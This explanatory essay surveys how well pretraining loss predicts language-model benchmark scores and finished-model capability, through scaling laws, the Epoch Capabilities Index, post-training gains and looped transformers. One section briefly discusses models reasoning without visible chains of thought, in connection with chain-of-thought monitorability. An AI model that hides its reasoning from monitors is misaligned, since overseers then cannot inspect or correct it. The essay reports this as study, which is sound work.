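Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Researchers first trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs, measured their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fitted a straight line relating this loss to training compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) relating loss to accuracy, and included the older Llama 2 models in this fit because they had used more compute than the small ones.

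Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, point out that Meta's accuracy forecast covered a single benchmark, the science test ARC-Challenge. They applied a similar method to eight benchmarks. Their sigmoid can be written as

$$\text{Acc}(L) = b - \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}$$

At very low loss, accuracy approaches b, which is close to 100%. At very high loss, it approaches b − a, which should be close to the score from guessing. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between these two limits and the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep the curve is.

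### A worked forecast

Bhagia and colleagues' fit for HellaSwag, which has four options per question, gives these two formulas:

$$L = 0.50 + \frac{11.23}{N^{0.20}} + \frac{60.37}{D^{0.26}} \qquad\qquad \text{Acc} = 0.99 - \frac{0.73}{1+e^{-12.74(L-0.77)}}$$

L is the loss on the correct continuation, in bits per byte. The published constants are rounded, so the results are only illustrative.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 3 billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens, which would take about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The expected loss is 0.50 + 0.143 + 0.095 = 0.738 bits per byte, and the second formula converts this to an accuracy of 69.8%. The table shows what happens if the true loss is 3% lower or higher than the forecast, and includes a weaker and a stronger model for comparison.

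| Model | Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 3% lower | Accuracy if the loss is 3% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1.000 | 29.7% | 31.3% | 28.6% |
| Planned model | 0.738 | 69.8% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
| Stronger model | 0.550 | 94.8% | 95.6% | 93.9% |

The planned model is on the steep part of the curve, where a 3% error in loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 5 points. The same percentage error shifts the other two forecasts by less than 2 points.

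Forecasting is also difficult when the small models are all weak. If they all score between 28% and 31%, noise can hide the slight upward trend, and researchers can't tell where the steep part of the curve begins. Many sigmoids would fit such data about equally well but give very different forecasts for a large model.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They forecast the average error rate on 17 tasks with a curve that has no upper bend:

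$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

L is the loss on ordinary web pages from C4, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The table shows the gap between the forecast and true error rates for the largest models, as a percentage of the true rate. The forecasts used 20 times less compute than training the models did.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
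|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

The forecasts for the average across tasks were excellent, but most forecasts for single tasks were poor. One likely reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The average is useful for judging a model's general level, but a developer can't use it to predict whether the model will be good at a particular task.

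The 0.05% error is probably partly due to luck. When Gadre and colleagues left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the error rose to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one 154-million-parameter model already scored 10 or more points above chance on each. A developer who wants to forecast performance on harder tasks can't limit the forecast to tasks that small models can already do.

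Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores on single tasks more accurately. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of data. They used the ladder to forecast the scores of two much larger models, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, which had the same architecture and mix of training data. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models combined. The table shows the errors for the 13B model.

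| Benchmark | Error in forecast loss | Error in forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.3 points |
| PIQA | 2.7% | 0.9 points |
| Social IQa | 3.6% | 1.7 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2% | 2.1 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5% | 3.5 points |
| OpenBookQA | 0.9% | 3.7 points |
| ARC-Easy | 16.0% | 10.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4% | 11.1 points |

The average error was 4.2 points, and 3.8 points for the 7B model. On CommonsenseQA, a bad loss forecast did little harm because the curve that converts loss to accuracy is shallow. At its steepest, HellaSwag's curve is about five times as steep. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was accurate but the conversion to accuracy was poor. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so its scores are noisy.

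When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data with a single formula, instead of predicting loss first, the average error rose above 30 points. In the two-step method, replacing the loss on correct answers with the loss on C4 web pages lowered the average error to about 2 points for the 7B model and 3.5 for the 13B. This was mostly because the ARC forecasts improved; those for MMLU and HellaSwag got worse. So ordinary pretraining loss can work about as well as a loss tailored to the task, at least when all the models share their training data and the tasks resemble the web text.

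### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, emergent abilities can't be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied how abilities emerge as loss falls, instead of as model size grows. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size. Another 28 small models showed the same relationship between loss and score.

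On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test (C-Eval), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. None of the 28 small models clearly rose above chance on them, so a forecast based only on the small models would have predicted no progress.

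Du and colleagues acknowledge that loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so the threshold of 2.2 applies only to these models. A developer also can't know a threshold until a model has crossed it.

Some researchers argue that sudden improvements in test results come from the scoring method. Gadre and colleagues recall a simple version of this argument. If a model has perplexity PP on an answer of ℓ tokens, the chance that it gets every token right is roughly PP^−ℓ. For a ten-token answer, that chance is 0.1% at a perplexity of 2, 16% at 1.2 and 39% at 1.1. As perplexity falls gradually, the score on a test that counts only perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises rapidly.

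Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring method caused the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval by measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The threshold was still there. They didn't repeat the check on GSM8K, where exact answers matter most, so the scoring could still explain part of the threshold on that benchmark.

The format of the questions may also explain the results on MMLU and C-Eval. Bhagia and colleagues tested their models in two formats. In the first, the model scores the full text of each answer separately, and the answer with the lowest loss counts as its choice. In the second, the model sees all the options and must name a letter. Small models improved steadily in the first format but were at chance in the second. In the letter format, each large model's scores jumped on every benchmark at the same point in training, after about 70,000 steps for the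 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B. The models probably learned at that point how to answer with a letter, which let them use knowledge they already had, since they are unlikely to have learned science and social reasoning at the same moment.

Bhagia and colleagues could still forecast MMLU scores in the letter format to within 0.4 points, but only by using results from the first quarter or half of the large models' own training. These forecasts are useful for deciding whether to finish a run, but they aren't available before it starts.

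### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss

Even without a threshold, accuracy on a multiple-choice test is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For each question, they calculated how closely the models' results tracked their training compute.

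On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed answers reduced this share to about 40%. Converting the results to right-or-wrong scores lowered the correlations further.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. A shift in probability from one wrong answer to another may change whether a question is scored as correct, depending on how close each wrong answer's probability is to the right answer's. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, but they found that a wrong answer's probability can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer.

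Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a loss that also takes the wrong answers into account. They could convert this loss to accuracy more reliably, with an average error of 2.75% compared with 3.6%. But the loss varied so little that tiny errors in predicting it caused large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. The final forecasts were worse overall, and the error on MMLU for the 7B model rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points.

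### How often do scores follow a regular curve?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved along a smooth, predictable curve. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

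That percentage shouldn't be taken as a general failure rate, because the models were small and many of the tasks were probably too hard for them. Some of the irregular curves could become regular in larger models. But a developer planning a large model has to forecast from small ones, and may see similar irregularities in them.

Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, they compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4 text, but at a lower loss when it was measured on computer code. Neither result shows which dataset gives better scores for the same training cost, because both depend on how well each set of models predicts the text used to measure loss.

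Small differences in how researchers run a benchmark can also affect how predictable its scores are. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in a later study that offered the models more answer choices and differed in other details. The later study showed no trend on BoolQ because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

### Bits per byte of the correct answers as a target

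Because accuracy causes much of the difficulty in forecasting, some researchers forecast only a model's loss on the correct answers. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy and similar scores with bits per byte of the correct answers on 30 benchmarks.

The study's main measure was a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, and the noise is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of its training. Both are relative to the average score, so the ratio doesn't depend on the unit. The table compares the usual score with bits per byte (BPB) on six benchmarks. The forecasts are for a 13-billion-parameter model and are based on models with at most about a billion parameters.

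| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, BPB | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

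Bits per byte had a lower forecast error than the usual score on 73% of the benchmarks. The gain was largest on mathematics and programming, where small models solve too few problems for the usual score to show much progress. Jeopardy and SQuAD were exceptions because small models can give the short answers these tests require, so the usual score had little noise.

The two error columns, however, measure different things. The second is the error in forecasting bits per byte, which a developer who wants to know how many programs will work still has to convert into a pass rate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) makes the same objection to forecasts of task loss in general, and adds that such forecasts require a fixed set of answers. A program can be correct without resembling the benchmark's answer, so a model that writes good programs in its own style could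 have a fairly high loss on those answers.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether such measures help developers choose between two training datasets. They trained 1,050 models, with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. A developer who picked the dataset that worked better for a 150-million-parameter model would have chosen correctly for the 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. None of eight scaling-law methods led to better choices for the same compute.

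On two programming benchmarks, the accuracy of small models was almost useless for choosing which dataset to train a large model on. Using the length-adjusted probability that the small models assigned to correct answers led to the right choice about 80% of the time, even though the goal was still to predict the large model's accuracy. This is better evidence that task performance can be forecast than a low error in predicting bits per byte, because the researchers checked the predictions against performance on the task. But the method didn't work on two mathematics benchmarks unless the researchers also measured the large models by probability instead of accuracy. Accuracy also became the better guide when the small models were close to the target size.

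### When forecasts hold

Forecasts are most reliable when the small models share the large model's training data and architecture and already do better than chance at the task. *Small-Scale Experiments* implies that new training data requires a new curve from loss to task score. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on filtered English web pages had predictable losses on German text but often not on code, so even the loss forecast can fail when the test text is unlike the training data.

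Forecast accuracy also depends on how much less compute the small models use than the large one. With the full ladder, which used 3.2% of the 7B model's compute, Bhagia and colleagues' forecast for MMLU was off by 1.3% of the true score. With only 0.1% of the compute, it was off by about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the same models for longer. For a 32B model with over 200 times the full ladder's compute, the forecasts were still within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but were again poor on ARC.

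Researchers can often tell in advance which forecasts to distrust by checking how much a benchmark's results fluctuate near the end of a small model's training. Heineman and colleagues saw one small model's ARC-Challenge accuracy vary by 1.7 points over its last 30 saved checkpoints, and no forecast can reliably be more precise than the score it predicts. In Bhagia and colleagues' experiments, benchmarks whose loss fluctuated more late in a small model's training also had larger errors when predicting accuracy from loss, with a correlation of 0.82. Averaging several checkpoints reduces this noise with little extra compute, and it lowered Heineman and colleagues' forecast errors on 20 of 30 benchmarks.

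*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that better methods can remove some of the remaining error. It replaces the fixed curve with a neural network trained on the records of many public models. The network uses a model's losses on individual tokens and the accuracies it has reached so far. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for sigmoid-type scaling laws, and it worked on model families outside its training data. Because it needs earlier accuracies, it is better suited to predicting the rest of a training run than to predicting a model's performance from loss alone.

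*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a recent finding that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions, with no need for loss as a middle step. Bhagia and colleagues got errors of over 30 points from a single formula, but theirs was a different formula with many more constants to fit. The same 2026 paper notes that post-training can change a model's scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. A forecast fitted to base models therefore predicts the base model's performance, and the finished model may do much better.

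## What does pretraining loss miss about a finished model?

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so it misses later gains from reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools, which can make the finished model far more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index where the top score rises about 17 points a year. Among open-weight reasoning models, roughly half of recent progress came at a fixed loss. Loss is a better guide to what a model can do without written reasoning, though some newer designs reportedly do better than their loss suggests.

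### Why ability can rise while loss stays the same

Suppose a base model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a programming task, and reinforcement learning produces a model that succeeds in 60%. The base model's loss is unchanged, so it doesn't reflect this improvement.

Written reasoning helps because an ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Suppose the held-out text contains "47 × 86 = 4,042". To get a low loss on the answer, the model has to come up with it immediately. A finished model can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two. Each step gives it more computation and a result it can look back at. The model can't do this in the loss test, because it has to predict the text as it stands, without adding its own working.

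Tools further widen the gap between pretraining loss and what a finished model can do. A model that can run programs doesn't need to do multiplication itself, and one that can search the web doesn't need to remember obscure dates, but loss is measured without these tools.

Some evidence suggests that recent progress depends on these conditions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

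### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

To find out how much the loss misses, researchers need a single score for a finished model's ability. Averaging benchmark results doesn't work well, because models are tested on different benchmarks and the older benchmarks are too easy for newer models. Epoch AI therefore estimates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale.

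Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

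The invented example below has two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1. Model B has taken only the hard one.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% |
| B | Not tested | 73% |

Model A's scores imply that it is 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 2 units apart. Model B is 1 unit above the hard benchmark, so it is 2 units more capable than A. The formula predicts that B would score about 95% on the easy benchmark.

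With real data, a program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until they fit the known scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The fit determines only the differences between models' capabilities, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

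Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular tests, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

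### Models with the same loss and different scores

In his December 2026 article replying to Pachocki, Kaplan compared several models' losses with their capability scores. The table shows the figures as oaoage reports them. The last column is a rough check, calculated by converting Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates to the ECI scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score in Kaplan's article | Ho and colleagues, converted |
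|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 141 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 140 |

oaoage labels these scores AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's public index. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about the group, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and now uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The page adds that the internal and public data have too little in common for the two sets of scores to be directly comparable.

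The last column shows that this makes little difference here. One unit in Ho and colleagues' results equals 23.8 points if the 130 on Epoch's scale refers to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common nickname for the October 2024 version.) Every converted score is within 2.5 points of the AECI figure. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 shrinks from 22 points to about 18, which is still large. Ho and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's private benchmarks.

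The new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o can't explain the gap either, because o1 and o3 came after the switch. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That is very likely right, but the o-series models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, so the figures don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the written reasoning.

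GPT-4.5 shows how much a better base model could add at the time. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but its score was 22 points higher. Ranking the three models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 well ahead of o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

Mowshowitz points out that loss in OpenAI's series changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz also reads the chart as showing similar losses for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. But Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro an ECI of 161.7, about 25 points above GPT-4.5, although the Pro version gets extra computation for each answer.

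The index sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that progress sped up at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025, by a similar factor. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes reflect large-scale reinforcement learning, which each company would have adopted at a different time. Others attribute Anthropic's later change to AI agents helping with its research, and we can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

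Each of these comparisons holds the loss fixed, so none can show whether the same reinforcement learning would have achieved more with a better base model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is unclear how much further progress in post-training depends on better base models, but find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Giving the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses would be a more direct test than any of the published pairs.

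### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

Pairs of models are easy to cherry-pick. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov instead used every open-weight reasoning model with both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. The sample has 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

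Ivanov measured the base models' losses on nine datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous material, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula:

$$\text{ECI} \approx a + bL + ct$$

L is the base model's loss, t is the finished model's release date in years, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI. The constant c, the expected gain in ECI per year among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

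Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight models had improved by 13.3 points a year since reasoning models appeared (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9), using the method behind Epoch AI's estimate of 16.6 points a year for all frontier models. About half of that progress, 6.9 points a year or 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%), came without any fall in loss.

Using only code, only web text or only the miscellaneous text barely changed the result. This partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that OpenAI's series measures loss on code and that recent models train more heavily on code. Results for individual datasets agreed less closely.

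The whole interval for c is well above zero, so nineteen models are enough to show that ability rose at a fixed loss, but they are too few to determine whether the share is closer to a third or three quarters. Using only one developer's models changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

Those error bars also depend on the formula being right, and there are several reasons to suspect 52% is somewhat high. Newer base models tend to have lower losses, so the effects of loss and release date are hard to separate. If measured loss is an imperfect measure of a base model's quality, the fit will attribute some of the improvement in base models to release date.

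Optimising for benchmarks would have a similar effect, because most such optimisation probably happens in post-training. If it added 2 points a year to the scores of open-weight models, the true gain at a fixed loss would be 4.9 points a year out of 11.3, or 43%. The two original rates also cover different groups, since the 6.9 points are an average over models of all sizes and the 13.3 points apply only to the best models.

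Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. All 19 models already reason in writing, so the estimate leaves out the jump from the move to reasoning, which for OpenAI was about 20 points in roughly a year. The share can also change. At OpenAI it was close to 100% for most of 2023 to 2025 and must have been lower since early 2026, when loss began to fall much faster. It could rise again if developers had reason to concentrate on post-training. The 52% is best treated as an average for one group of developers over 18 months.

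### How well models use many output tokens

OpenAI's recent figures show the opposite pattern. Its losses have fallen several times faster since early 2026, but its capability scores have not sped up to match. On 5 December 2026, METR published a possible explanation by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) summarises it.

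Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in its trend when the losses do. The three researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices allow models as much output as they need, so this skill raises scores on both. The invented scores below are for two models with the same loss.

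| Output tokens per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 62% |

Model A gains little from writing more, perhaps because it repeats itself or builds on early mistakes. Model B can check its work and start again. The two models would differ by 22 points on a benchmark that allows long answers, but this difference would not appear in their pretraining loss or on a test with short answers.

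The balance between the two sources of progress may also have shifted over time. Suppose a company's models gain 16 points a year, 2 from better base models and 14 from better use of tokens. If the split changes to 10 and 6, base models contribute five times as much each year, but the total stays at 16. The trend in losses would then break sharply even though capability scores kept rising in a straight line.

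The idea fits OpenAI's flat losses before 2026 well. It fits the period since then only if one source of progress slowed down just as the other sped up. That would be quite a coincidence unless OpenAI moved effort from one to the other.

Capability scores may also have sped up in a way the data can't show yet. Epoch AI's 95% interval for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which covers almost five months of progress at 16.6 points a year. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis in its *Notes*, which it describes as rough research updates and speculation. One test of the explanation would be to give every model the same small number of output tokens and see whether scores then follow loss more closely.

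### What models can do without written reasoning

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. OpenAI had already published this relationship for its own models, measuring ability by their time horizon on tasks completed without written reasoning.

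This is roughly what one would expect, because answering immediately is much closer to the loss test than working through a problem over thousands of tokens is. In the loss test and in an immediate answer, the model has only a fixed amount of computation before it predicts the next token. Post-training can still improve immediate answers, for example by teaching the model the right format, but it has less room to improve them than to improve answers that follow long reasoning.

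Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, describes evidence that includes a check on 25 open-weight models, with perplexity estimated on one alignment team's code, documents and Slack messages. The post estimates that OpenAI's internal model can do, without visible reasoning, tasks that take a person about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50).

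The relationship is hard to study from outside because companies don't always let users switch reasoning off. The analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the samples, and for the remaining Claude models it counted any sample with reasoning as wrong. This could understate a model's score by up to 10 percentage points, so part of the scatter around the fitted line may come from the scoring method.

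GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly do much better without written reasoning than expected from their losses. GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses this design and the rumours about the model. An ordinary transformer passes each token once through a stack of different layers. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Zhang, 2026) explains that a looped transformer runs a shared block of layers several times. It can therefore do more computation per token without adding parameters or writing anything out.

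According to Barlark, GPT-6 Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line for earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's own line includes Astra, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes it look normal, so draganover refitted the line without Astra, which is the right way to check for an outlier.

The gaps may be smaller than they sound, because a standard deviation here is the typical distance of the earlier models from the line. If that distance were 1 percentage point, 6.6 standard deviations would be less than 7 points. The standard deviation is also uncertain because there are few earlier models. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large on two benchmarks.

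Looping could plausibly cause such a gap. Most words in ordinary text take little thought to predict, so extra computation would lower the average loss only slightly, but it could help a lot with problems that take several steps. The Astra models probably differ from their predecessors in other ways, including their post-training, so two outliers can't show that looping is the reason.

Looped models also provide a clear case of ability rising without further training. Zhang compared a model's final prediction for each token with its prediction from an earlier loop, and used the difference to guide the choice of token. This raised the score of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 61.9% to 73.3%. Another looped model, Huginn, improved from 22.6% to 31.7% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Neither model's parameters nor its base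 loss changed.

### When longer pretraining makes the finished model worse

Pretraining loss can also fall while the finished model gets worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of instructions and good answers, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks.

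Springer and colleagues' explanation is that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model had learned. They found the same sensitivity when they added random noise to the parameters instead of fine-tuning them, which suggests the problem doesn't come from a particular set of fine-tuning examples.

This does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that continued training pushes a model towards flatter settings, where small changes to the parameters matter less. They studied models that had almost reached the lowest possible loss on artificial text, while OLMo-1B was still learning from real text and was nowhere near that limit.

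OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the 20 recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues. A large frontier model is unlikely to have been trained on so many tokens per parameter, so the effect is a greater concern for small models with very long training runs. For those models, the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best to fine-tune, and a developer can find out only by fine-tuning several checkpoints and testing the results.

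## Does falling loss warn of dangerous capabilities?

Falling loss is a reasonable warning that dangerous abilities in general are growing. It doesn't show which ones a model has, and nobody has yet used it to predict which ones will appear next. Hacking ability and hazardous knowledge mostly grow along with general ability, so models with much lower losses usually have more of both. But hacking ability grew quickly in 2025, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed. A developer can also remove much of a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject, probably without noticeably changing its average loss.

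The question involves three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Dangerous abilities tend to grow as loss falls.
- A model's loss shows which dangerous abilities it has.
- Developers can use loss to name the dangerous abilities that future models will have.

### Pachocki's account

In November 2026, Pachocki linked levels of loss to particular abilities. The table shows the labels on OpenAI's chart. *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists them with the exact losses. The last row is a range that no OpenAI model had reached.

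| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.913 | GPT-4 | Better answers when it thinks first |
| 0.871 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | Practical programming |
| 0.828 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Expertise in cybersecurity |
| 0.761 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solving a Millennium Prize problem |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Further abilities, not specified |

If the losses are in nats, e^−loss is the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave the correct next token. This was 37% for GPT-3.5, 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 would correspond to about 50%. You couldn't tell from these percentages alone that one model can hold a conversation and another can break into computer networks.

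The post and the chart describe the change in cybersecurity differently. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that losses below 0.8 brought the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics". The chart labels GPT-5.6 Sol a cybersecurity expert at a higher loss, 0.828. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model can be an expert without being transformative, but neither is precise enough to test.

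The strongest evidence in Pachocki's account comes from mathematics. OpenAI had an internal evaluation of models on open problems, and major results began to arrive one after another when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This is better evidence than a label on a chart because the evaluation stayed the same while the model changed. However, it was a single switch, and the new model probably differed in its post-training too. OpenAI also used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Millennium Prize problem, so that result depended on heavy computation as well as on the model.

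### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of human extinction from AI, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the reply next to OpenAI's chart.

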